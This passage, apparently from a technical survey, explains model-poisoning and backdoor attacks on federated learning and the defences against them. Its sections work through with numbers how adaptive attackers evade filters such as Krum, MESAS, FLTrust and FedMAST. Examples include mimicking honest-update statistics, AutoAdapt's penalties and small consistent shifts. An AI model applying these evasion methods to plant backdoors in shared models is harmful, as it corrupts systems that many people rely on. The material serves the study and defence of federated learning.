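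An attacker's disguise can succeed even when the attack fails. When Krauß and Dmitrienko's attackers imitated an honest update in the last layer only, FLTrust gave them more weight than the honest clients and gave seven of the eleven honest clients no weight at all. Backdoor accuracy was still low because little of the backdoor remained in the attackers' updates. However, excluding so many honest clients slows training.

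### The room that many weights leave

A large model gives attackers room to hide even without a special training method. Suppose that each of d weights in an honest update typically differs from the honest average by σ. Squared differences add up, so the whole update lies at a distance of

√(d × σ²) = σ√d

from the average. If an attacker takes such an update and moves a single weight by σ√d, the squared distance doubles and the distance rises by a factor of only √2. With eleven million weights and σ = 0.0006, the honest distance is about 2. The attacker can move one weight by 2, more than 3,000 times its usual variation, and the total distance rises to just 2.8.

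El Mhamdi and colleagues used this slack in 2018 to attack Krum. As *Cronus* (2019) describes the attack, the adversary sees all the honest updates, sets one weight to a large value and gives every other weight the honest average. Removing the ordinary variation from the other weights offsets the distance added by the large value, so even the factor of √2 disappears. Krum then adopts the whole update, and the one extreme weight ruins the model's accuracy.

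The attack is easy to detect by checking each weight separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a defence called Bulyan, which first uses a rule such as Krum to select updates by their overall distance, then applies a form of trimmed mean to each weight. A limit on the largest change to any one weight would also work if it were close to the range of honest changes.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that avoids checks on single weights by moving every weight a little. The attackers estimate the honest average and spread σ of each weight, then shift each weight from that average by a fraction of σ. The table compares a shift of σ/2 with an honest update and the single-weight attack, assuming that honest differences are independent and every weight has the same σ.

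| Update | Distance from honest average | Distance from an honest update | Largest difference in one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | σ√d | 1.41 σ√d | a few σ |
| One weight moved, the rest average | σ√d | 1.41 σ√d | σ√d |
| Every weight shifted by σ/2 | 0.5 σ√d | 1.12 σ√d | 0.5σ |

The update with small shifts is closer to the average than a typical honest update, so a filter that removes outliers would reject honest clients first. The shifts still add up because all the attackers make the same ones. In a round with eleven honest and nine malicious clients, the attackers move the average by 9/20 × 0.5, or about 0.23, in units of σ√d. The honest clients' differences mostly cancel and move it by √11/20, or about 0.17, in the same units.

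According to *A Little Is Enough*, an attacker needs only a few malicious clients against Krum, just enough to estimate the average and spread of the updates from those they train honestly themselves. A single client can then submit the poisoned update, since Krum selects only one. The attack also worked against Bulyan, which is claimed to resist up to a quarter of clients being malicious. That quarter can supply as much as half of the updates that pass Bulyan's first stage, which makes the second stage's task much harder.

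In the Min-Max attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, the attacker chooses a harmful direction and moves as far as possible from the average honest update, while staying within a set distance of every honest update. That limit is the largest distance between any two honest updates. Suppose the honest updates each lie 2 from their average, in perpendicular directions. Any two of them are then √8 apart, so an attacker moving in another perpendicular direction can also move 2 away from the average.

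Unusual honest clients can let the attacker move farther from the average. If one honest client's update is at a distance of 6 from the average, the attacker gains nothing, because its update must stay close enough to that one too. If two honest updates are at a distance of 6 in different directions, the attacker's update can also be 6 from the average. A pairwise limit therefore becomes much looser once several honest clients have rare data.

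Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, argue that a perturbation too small to detect is also less likely to have much effect on the global model. Their argument is reasonable for untargeted attacks on clients with similar data, the case they study. It is less convincing for backdoors, because changing the answer on a few rare inputs may require only a small change in weights. It also applies to one update at a time, but individually harmless shifts can add up when there are many attackers.

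### Matching many measures at once

A server could respond by checking several measures in every layer, which makes the fixed penalty described earlier hard to tune. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoAdapt, a method for testing defences against an attacker who can adapt to many measures at once. The attacker first trains honest models on its own clients' data and records the lowest and highest value of each measure, then trains a poisoned model with these values as limits. The penalty for breaking a limit rises automatically while the model is outside the range and switches off once the model is inside. The attacker doesn't need to set the penalty's strength in advance, and limits the model already satisfies don't interfere with learning the backdoor.

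The main tests again used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and nine malicious clients out of 20, and all clients had similar data. The backdoor made the model classify green cars as birds. Each measure has a minimum and a maximum limit. Krauß and colleagues divided the network into seven layers.

| Part of the model | Measures | Limits | Fixed penalty | AutoAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | cosine | 2 | met | met |
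| Last layer | cosine | 2 | met | met |
| Every layer | cosine | 14 | at least one layer missed | met |
| Whole model | cosine and Euclidean | 4 | met | met |
| Last layer | cosine and Euclidean | 4 | met | met |
| Every layer | cosine and Euclidean | 28 | at least one layer missed | 26 met, two missed slightly |

The two missed limits left a total penalty of about 0.00001, too small for an ordinary outlier test to detect. When the fixed penalty had to match the cosine in every layer, it failed in the first convolutional layer. Even where it succeeded, it caused unusual spikes in the smallest and largest weight changes.

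Krauß and colleagues got similar results with two other image datasets, two other networks and later training rounds. They also tested clients that each drew about half their data from one class. The honest ranges were wider in that test, which should have made them easier to match, but the poisoned models also started farther outside them, and matching took longer.

AutoAdapt added a modest amount of computation. An unadapted client finished training in 10.9 seconds, and an AutoAdapt client took 14.6 to 20.5 seconds, depending on when the limits took effect. Trying nine settings of the fixed penalty took 229 seconds. A defence therefore can't assume that matching requires too much computation for an attacker.

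The effect on accuracy is less clear. Krauß and colleagues say that main-task accuracy showed nothing unusual and even rose slightly over the previous global model, but they give no figures. In a run of 100 passes over the data, the training loss with and without AutoAdapt was nearly identical except just after the limits took effect. By contrast, Krauß and Dmitrienko saw accuracy drop by 14 points with a fixed penalty. A penalty that switches off probably does less damage, but the two tests also used different backdoors and started from different global models.

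AutoAdapt also faced four defences:

- Clustering by cosine separated the unadapted attackers from the honest clients. After adaptation, it removed only one honest client, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%.
- Matching each last layer's distance from the global model was enough to get past FoolsGold, although Krauß and colleagues report no backdoor accuracy for this test.
- Krum and Multi-Krum selected only poisoned models, and backdoor accuracy was 100% with both.

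The Krum results provide little evidence about AutoAdapt, because Krum had also selected a poisoned model in Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic test, where the attackers did not try to adapt. The FoolsGold result is more surprising, since matching Euclidean distance had not been enough to evade FoolsGold in the earlier test. AutoAdapt may have succeeded because it worked directly on the last layer. The 100% figures may also be based on few images. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's test of a similar backdoor, cars in front of striped walls, every reported value was a multiple of 20%, as it would be with only five test images.

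Krauß and colleagues did not aim to defeat every defence, and they did not test their method against FLAME, FLTrust or multi-metric filters. The method requires a penalty that training can reduce in small steps. One of the measures in MESAS, the number of weights that increased, cannot provide such a penalty because a tiny change in a weight usually does not change the count. When Krauß and Dmitrienko used their own rescaled penalties to match four of the MESAS measures, the attack showed up in the other two, the count and the variance of the weights.

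Most of the adapted models sat at the edge of the honest range, because the penalty no longer applied once they entered it. A server that checks only for values outside the range would accept them all, but several clients bunched at the edge could still look suspicious. Krauß and colleagues point out that the attacker can avoid this by giving each client a slightly different range.

### What the attacker has to know

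To match a measure, the attacker must know which measures the server uses and what values are normal in the current round. Krauß and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's code and can work out the normal range from honest models trained on captured clients. Two such models are enough to define a range. An attacker with only one client can aim for a single value instead. The range changes as training progresses, so the attacker must estimate it again every round.

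The estimate is good when all clients have similar data, because the attacker's honest models then resemble everyone else's. If the captured clients have unusual data, even their honest models may lie outside the range the server considers normal. An attacker who can only feed bad examples to a client cannot use penalties or frozen layers, because these require control of the training software. Under FLTrust, an attacker who hasn't seen the root dataset also doesn't know the exact reference update.

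Most of these attacks assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* tests whether sharing is necessary. Each attacker uses only its own data and the global models it has received, and doesn't know the server's defence. It trains honestly, then moves its model in a harmful direction by a distance estimated from past changes in the global model.

In the more effective version, the formulas in *XFED* move the local model straight towards zero, shrinking all its weights by the same proportion. The attackers don't have to agree on this direction, because their local models all lie close to G and the direction to zero is nearly the same for each of them.

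Some cosine checks, such as FLAME's comparison of local models with each other, would miss the attack because shrinking a model doesn't change its angle with G or with other local models. The cosine between the update and G, which AlignIns uses, should show the attack much more clearly, because each malicious update gains a part that points directly against G. The tests in *XFED* did not include a defence that measures this cosine.

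The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four attacks removed on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the 50 clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was between 80% and 87%, depending on the defence. PoisonedFL uses fake clients to push the model in a consistent direction from round to round.

| Server's rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | PoisonedFL | *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
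| Plain averaging | 38.9 | 22.1 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 18.8 | 20.5 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.6 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 20.6 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FoolsGold | 10.9 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 53.6 |
| FLAME | 62.2 | 28.4 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The attackers in *XFED* shared no information but did at least as much damage as most colluding attackers, so an untargeted attack doesn't require collusion. *XFED* somewhat overstates its attack's advantage. PoisonedFL did much more damage against the median, and *A Little Is Enough* did slightly more against Multi-Krum.

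FLTrust held all four attacks to less than nine points, probably because it compares updates with a direction the attackers cannot influence. A skewed root dataset weakened it, as it had in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and its accuracy on records of customer purchases fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

An attacker whose malicious clients don't communicate with each other still needs many of them. On handwritten digits, 5% of clients was enough to break FLAME and FoolsGold, but the main tests used 20%. In one simulation with 50,000 clients, 500 of them in each round, 20% would be about 10,000 devices. *XFED* suggests that malware could infect this many clients and cites past malware campaigns as precedents. It also rejects the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is adequate in practice. But its tests used at least 1% malicious clients, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues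 consider realistic, so they don't settle the dispute. *XFED* also didn't test backdoors.

### Small steps in a consistent direction

An attacker can also keep every update short and push in the same direction over many rounds. As with clipping, a test applied to each round separately measures only the short updates, not their growing total.

PoisonedFL relies on this kind of consistency. Its results in the table suggest it works best against aggregation rules that let part of each malicious update through, such as the median and the trimmed mean. It did far less damage under Multi-Krum and FLAME, which can exclude a whole update. If the server rejects the attacker's updates in most rounds, little of their effect can accumulate in the global model.

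Small steps take the attacker longer and require it to take part often, with either many captured devices or fake clients. *XFED* notes that a server which verifies its clients may detect the fake ones. In a small federation, where the same members return every round, the server can add up each client's updates. A client that always pushes the model in the same direction would have an unusually long total, even if each update was short. However, an honest client with rare data could also have a long total if the global model never learned its examples, because its updates would keep pushing the model towards them.

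## Combining distance with other checks

A poisoned update that looks normal on one measure may look abnormal on another, so some defences check several at once. Others use information beyond the current round's updates, such as clean data on the server or a record of each client's past updates.

### How MESAS works

MESAS, the filter by Krauß and Dmitrienko, uses six measures: an update's Euclidean length, the cosine between the local and global models, the number of weights that increased, the variance of the local weights, and the smallest and largest changes to any weight. The server computes each measure for the whole model and for every layer, then works through a loop:

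1. For each measure, it finds the median of the clients' values and assumes that this value is honest. It makes one list of how far the values above the median lie from it, and another for the values below.
2. It compares the two lists. A t-test compares their averages, Levene's test their spreads, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test their whole distributions. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. The server also looks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
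3. If a p-value is below a set threshold, or a value breaks the three-deviation rule, the server sorts the clients into two clusters by that measure and marks the smaller cluster as malicious.
4. After checking every measure, it removes all marked clients and starts again with the rest. It stops when the tests find nothing more.

Suppose eleven honest updates have lengths spread evenly from 1.90 to 2.10, and nine malicious ones have length 3. The median is 2.09, near the top of the honest range. The ten values below it differ from it by 0.10 on average, and the ten above it by 0.82, which gives a t-test p-value below 0.0001. Clustering then picks out the nine long updates. The three-deviation rule would have missed them, because nine extreme values raise the standard deviation so much that each lies only 1.1 deviations from the mean. That rule is useful against a lone attacker, who has little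 effect on the average.

The tests detect a lopsided distribution around the median, so malicious clients could evade them by spreading their values on both sides of it. If five malicious clients sent updates of length 3 and four sent updates of length 1, the average distance from the median would be 0.52 above it and 0.44 below it. None of the tests on length would then detect the attack, though a test on another measure might. In the experiments by Krauß and Dmitrienko, the attackers instead aimed for values typical of honest clients.

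### Results against adapted attacks

With nine malicious clients out of 20 and similar data on every client, MESAS gave the same accuracies as averaging only the honest clients. This was true both when attackers froze the last layer and when they matched honest clients' distance from G. In a test where half of each client's images came mostly from one class and attackers matched honest clients' cosine with G, backdoor accuracy was 1.45% under MESAS and 79.21% under Multi-Krum.

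Attackers who matched four of the measures still stood out in the other two, the variance and the number of increased weights. In a few runs they also matched the variance, but doing so severely reduced main-task accuracy. They never matched all six measures.

The number of weights that an update increases is hard to control through training, but editing the weights afterwards may be much easier. Suppose honest clients increase 5.5 million of ResNet-18's eleven million weights and the attacker increases only 5 million. The attacker could choose half a million weights that fell by 0.00001 and make them rise by 0.00001 instead. The count would then match the honest clients', and the model would move by only 0.00002 × √500,000, or about 0.014. Krauß and Dmitrienko allow their attacker to edit weights directly, but don't report trying this.

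MESAS was not among the defences tested against AutoAdapt, nor among the many that Fenaux and colleagues attacked. The most similar defence they tested was the filter by Huang and colleagues, which combines Manhattan length, Euclidean length and cosine. Four malicious clients out of 20 defeated it, reaching a backdoor accuracy of 98.86%.

### Results on very different client data

Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested MESAS on their hardest data split, in which some clients have no examples of some classes. The nine existing defences left most of the backdoor in place on this split, while MESAS lowered backdoor accuracy from 77.37% to 2.37%. The paper also gives results for a model after one training round, and for a federation of 100 clients with 20 in each round.

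| Test | Measure | All clients averaged | Honest clients only | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clients, round 50 | Backdoor accuracy | 77.4% | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 clients, round 50 | Main-task accuracy | 38.7% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| 20 clients, round 1 | Backdoor accuracy | 80.9% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 20 clients, round 1 | Main-task accuracy | 32.6% | 36.1% | 35.1% |
| 100 clients, round 50 | Backdoor accuracy | 70.6% | 15.1% | 2.0% |
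| 100 clients, round 50 | Main-task accuracy | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.0% |

A perfect filter would have given the "honest clients only" results. In the first test, MESAS had lower backdoor accuracy than that, so it must have rejected some honest clients, accepted some malicious ones, or both. Any honest clients it rejected may have had unusual data that made the model give the attacker's answer by mistake. Part of the fall to 2.37% was therefore due to luck in which clients remained.

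Most of the 41.6% in round 1 was error that honest training alone would have caused. FLTrust did better in that round, with 23.0% backdoor accuracy and 57.3% main-task accuracy, possibly because it stayed close to the starting model, which already had 59.5% main-task accuracy. All the models in these tests were inaccurate, so it is unclear how MESAS would perform on very different client data once a model works well.

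### False alarms from many tests

Running many tests raises the chance that one of them will flag honest clients. If the server divides the model into seven layers, as in the AutoAdapt experiments, it has eight units to check, including the whole model. Six measures and three tests for each unit make 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 tests. Krauß and Dmitrienko use a stricter threshold when clients' data are similar and a looser one when they differ. If each test gives a false alarm at the rate its threshold implies, one pass through the loop produces the following:

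| Clients' data | Threshold | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one, if tests are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| Lopsided in much the same way | 0.001 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Different mixtures and missing classes | 0.03 | 4.3 | 99% |

The expected number of false alarms is the same whether or not the tests are independent. The tests overlap heavily, because three use the same two lists and a long update affects several measures, so some rounds will tend to have no false alarms and others many. Dividing the model more finely would add more false alarms. ResNet-18 has 62 arrays of trainable weights, and checking each would require 1,134 tests and give about 34 expected false alarms at the loosest threshold.

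The server applies the three-deviation rule in addition to these tests. With 20 honest clients and 48 measures for each, it checks 960 values per round. If the values for each measure follow a bell curve, about 0.05% of them will lie more than three sample standard deviations from their mean, which causes about one false alarm every two rounds. These false alarms nearly disappear in experiments where nine of the 20 clients are attackers. Once the server has removed the attackers, only eleven values remain for each measure, and none can be more than 3.02 sample standard deviations from the mean. Such experiments may therefore underestimate false alarms in rounds without an attack.

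Even so, MESAS often removed honest clients in the tests with similar data:

| Attack | Honest clients removed, out of eleven |
|---|---|
| Pixel trigger | 0 |
| Sign reversal | 0 |
| Noise added to the weights | 0 |
| Semantic backdoor | 1 |
| Random labels | 1 |
| Edge case | 2 |
| Label flip | 2 |
| Pervasive backdoor | 5 |
| Clean-label | 9 |

Krauß and Dmitrienko use "false positive" inconsistently, so some of these figures need interpretation. For example, they report two false positives for both the edge-case and the label-flip attacks. Main-task accuracy was 63.15% in both tests, which suggests that the server kept the same nine honest clients and no malicious ones.

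In total, MESAS removed 20 of 99 honest clients, far more than chance should produce at a threshold of 0.0001. The honest values may not have been symmetrical around the median, or the clustering may have grouped honest outliers with the attackers. There are no reported counts for very different client data, where the threshold is 300 times as high. Operators also have to choose the threshold without seeing the data, which Krauß and Dmitrienko call the method's major limitation.

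MESAS took 24.37 seconds per round, compared with 7.92 for FLAME and 0.12 for plain averaging. This delay is acceptable for hospitals that train for minutes or hours between rounds, but the method's usefulness depends more on how many honest clients it rejects.

### Hammer and Anvil

Even with more measures of the same updates, an attacker who can stay within the range of honest updates on all of them can still evade detection. Fenaux and colleagues propose Hammer and Anvil, which combines filtering with a repair step that doesn't depend on identifying attackers.

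Their theory uses an attack's deviation, the distance between the average honest and average malicious updates, instead of its distance from G. If honest clients move the model by an average of (2, 0) and malicious clients leave it unchanged, the attack's distance from G is 0 but its deviation is 2.

The anvil is a defence against large deviations, such as a filter for outliers or a rule that limits each update's influence. The hammer is a defence against small deviations. After averaging, the server briefly trains the new global model on clean data (fine-tuning) to overwrite a weak backdoor. Suppose the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above 3 and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below 2. An attack can then succeed only if its deviation is between 2 and 3. If the hammer instead works up to 3.5, the two defences together cover every deviation.

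Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences has this overlap, and they support the idea with experiments but do not prove it. Their theory also describes an attack by a single distance, although equally large changes in weights can affect a model's behaviour very differently.

Some of their own results contradict the claim that an anvil always stops attacks with a large enough deviation. They class median of means as an anvil. This defence divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. Two malicious clients out of 20 defeated it with extremely long updates, reaching 99.81% backdoor accuracy. The theory fits filters that discard outliers better than it fits rules, such as clipping, that only limit them.

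### Attackers who see everything

To test defences, Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. Real attackers are unlikely to know this much, but a defence that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones.

Against Krum, the attacker starts with the average malicious update u and the average honest update h, then searches for the largest α between 0 and 1 for which Krum still selects

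αu + (1 − α)h

The attack simulates Krum at each step and halves the search range up to ten times, which locates α to within about 0.001. Against the filter by Huang and colleagues, the attackers train their models to get good scores and to make the honest clients' scores worse. This works because the filter scores each client by its distances from the others, so malicious updates affect everyone's score. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that when a measure cannot guide training directly, attackers can use a substitute that can. A substitute might also help an attacker match the number of increased weights, which MESAS checks.

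The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence.

| Defence | Malicious clients, out of 20 | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Filter by Huang and colleagues | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |

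Fenaux and colleagues say their attacks break 13 defences with at most four malicious clients. They designed attacks for all 13 but ran them on only seven, including clipping and FLAME. They expect the other six to fail because they rely on similar principles or contain a part that had already failed. AlignIns, one of those six, did well against its designers' own adaptive attacks but has not yet been tested against this stronger attacker.

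Three combinations worked in every setting tested: fine-tuning with FLAME, with Krum, and with the filter by Huang and colleagues. All four methods had failed when used alone. This supports the idea that filtering and fine-tuning have different weaknesses, but a differently designed attack might still succeed.

### The need for clean data

The fine-tuning step needs examples that resemble the clients' data and contain no poison. Fenaux and colleagues use 2,000 images, which is 4% of all the training data and slightly fewer than the 2,400 an average client has. FLTrust typically uses 100 examples. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the examples could come from a trusted client, public data, or users who agree to share some of their own data.

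A group of hospitals might let one trusted member fine-tune the model on its own patients' scans. The operator of a phone keyboard would have more trouble getting suitable data because users' messages stay on their phones.

Like FLTrust's root dataset, the clean set may contain none of the rare inputs that a backdoor targets. Fine-tuning then has no examples that directly correct the model's output on those inputs. It could still weaken the backdoor by changing shared weights, but those changes might equally erase what the model had learned from an honest client with rare images.

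Fine-tuning itself can damage a model. Fenaux and colleagues began with super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate sharply to disturb a backdoor. In federated models, the high learning rate often made the corrections grow out of control and destroyed the model. They fixed this by clipping each correction to a bound that depends mainly on the number of clean examples. This bound applies to the server's own training steps, not to the clients' updates.

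### A client's history

A server without clean data can compare each client's update with that client's earlier ones, as FLDetector does. This could expose a client that suddenly changes its behaviour, even if its new update resembles other clients' updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko criticise FLDetector's storage and running time. A full ResNet-18 update takes about 44 megabytes, for example, so ten rounds of updates from 20 clients would take up nearly nine gigabytes.

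Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, combine history with distance, direction and layer checks in a defence called FedMAST. The server computes 22 features of each update, including its length, its distance from the round's average, and the share of the change in the last layer. It expresses each feature as a robust deviation z from the round's median, so that a few extreme clients have little effect on the scale. It then makes three main checks:

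- how far the client's features are from those of other clients in the round;
- how unusual certain pairs of features are together;
- how far the features are from those of updates it accepted in earlier rounds.

A client normally fails if it exceeds the limits of at least two of these checks. The second check combines two deviations as √(z₁² + z₂²). If both are 2.5, neither exceeds a limit of 3, but their combined score is about 3.5. The combined score is meant to catch attackers who reduce one irregularity and create a smaller one elsewhere.

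FedMAST also tracks slow changes in how strongly each client's update concentrates on a few directions within the weight matrices of the middle and late layers. It keeps a running average of this signed score, giving 70% weight to the past and 30% to the latest score. A malicious client that scores 0.6 every time keeps an average of 0.6, while the average of an honest client that alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 soon swings between only about 0.1 and −0.1. Once a client has taken part at least five times, the server can flag it on this basis alone.

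Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, over 200 rounds. In the table, backdoor accuracy is the average over the last 100 rounds. The layer-wise gradient alignment attack makes a poisoned update point in the same direction as honest ones in every layer.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Backdoor accuracy | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
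|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty with scaling | 1 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| LPA, which poisons critical layers | 1 | 1.0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Layer-wise gradient alignment | 3 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| Distributed trigger | 4 | 0.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 1.2% | 0% | 9.8% |

The running average was most useful against layer-wise gradient alignment, where it flagged 89.0% of the malicious updates, while each of the three main checks flagged at most 1.8%. Without the running average, FedMAST caught only 29.6% of them, and backdoor accuracy rose from 1.2% to 24.1% during the attack. Against 3DFed, the running average caught none of the malicious updates and the main checks caught all of them. These results are good evidence that the checks contribute different information.

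The main tests gave FedMAST an advantage, because the server started with records from 50 rounds without attackers. In a further test, the server had no records and one attacker was active from the start. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, when backdoor accuracy was about 20%, then rejected all the later ones. This attacker scaled up its updates, and a subtler one that was also active from the start might have more success in getting its behaviour recorded as normal.

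The server repeatedly rejected updates from some of the same honest clients. Across the six tests, five clients made up 6.5% of honest clients' appearances but 33.2% of wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69.2% of their updates. Main-task accuracy stayed around 94% to 96%, so an operator monitoring only accuracy might not notice that the model was learning little from these clients. In a separate analysis under layer-wise gradient alignment, the most frequently rejected clients had class mixtures much like those of other clients, so unusual labels do not explain all wrongful rejections.

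Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack against FedMAST. The attackers knew the method and trained their own honest models as a guide, but couldn't see other clients' updates or the server's thresholds and records. They poisoned only critical layers, added noise elsewhere, and adjusted the direction and length of each update to resemble an honest one. FedMAST accepted none of their updates, and backdoor accuracy was 0.95%, compared with 26.23% under FLAME and 98.70% under AlignIns.

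This result offers limited reassurance because each of the three main checks flagged at least 99.5% of the malicious updates, which means the attackers had barely hidden the features they set out to hide. This disguise failed, but the test provides little evidence about an attacker who can match the features or train against the running average. Subramanian and colleagues leave that case for future work.

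A history also requires clients to keep the same identity, and an attacker who can create new identities could discard a bad record. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, a client takes about 50 rounds on average to appear five times, and phones in a large federation may never appear that often.

### Traces left by compression

Clients often compress their updates to send less data. In lossy compression, the restored update differs slightly from the original. Shome and Eiers use the pattern of these differences in a defence called CRAFT.

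The server restores every update it receives, then expresses each weight's change relative to the round's median and typical spread. It compresses and restores the result itself, so malicious clients cannot send false measurements. It records five features: the relative error, the cosine between the versions before and after compression, the mean squared error, the change in the number of near-zero values, and the amount of compression. It then finds the smallest region centred on one client that contains more than half of the clients, and gives each client a weight of

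1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

where d is the client's distance from the centre divided by the region's radius. A client halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.5, while one at the edge has only 0.06. The server uses these weights to compute a weighted median of the updates.

Compression cannot add information to an update, but it may make some patterns easier to detect. It may also partly measure distance, because an update far from the round's median has larger values before recompression, which can produce larger errors. On average, the mean squared error contributed 46.1% of the separation between honest and malicious clients, more than any other feature. Shome and Eiers do not compare CRAFT with a simple limit on length, so it is hard to tell how much compression improves on measuring distance directly.

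The tests covered six untargeted attacks on three datasets, with nine malicious clients out of 25 and similar data on every client. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. DnC, which looks for suspicious directions and removes the clients that score highest along them, was best in eight. But unlike CRAFT, DnC must be given the number of malicious clients or an upper limit on it.

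One attacker knew how CRAFT worked and searched for the attack strength that would do the most damage after the server weighted the updates. On CIFAR-10, the tuned attack did little more harm than the ordinary one. On pictures of clothing, it lowered accuracy more than the ordinary attack and sometimes gained more influence, though always less than the malicious clients' 36% share. The attacker could adjust only the strength of one attack, not the pattern of changes within the update. Shome and Eiers did not test backdoors, and they expect the method to weaken when honest clients' data differ strongly.

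### Signs of a backdoor in individual neurons

MARS, the 2025 defence by Wan and colleagues, checks each local model for signs of a backdoor instead of measuring how far the model has moved. As Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server gives every neuron a score called backdoor energy and keeps the highest scores in each layer. It then divides the clients into two clusters based on how these scores are distributed.

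The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which for two equally long lists is the average difference between values in the same position after sorting both. If an honest client's highest scores are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and another client's are 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.6, and the distance is about 0.93. Because the lists are sorted, two malicious clients can look alike even if their backdoors use different neurons. The server trusts the cluster with lower scores or, in a variant meant to resist adaptive attackers, the larger cluster.

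Scoring individual neurons, as MARS does, can help when a poisoned update has an ordinary length, as 3DFed's can. But an attacker may be able to spread the backdoor over many neurons so that none scores highly. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack that does this by training the poisoned model to reduce its Wasserstein distance from honest ones. They did not run it, so its effects on MARS and on the backdoor's strength remain unmeasured.
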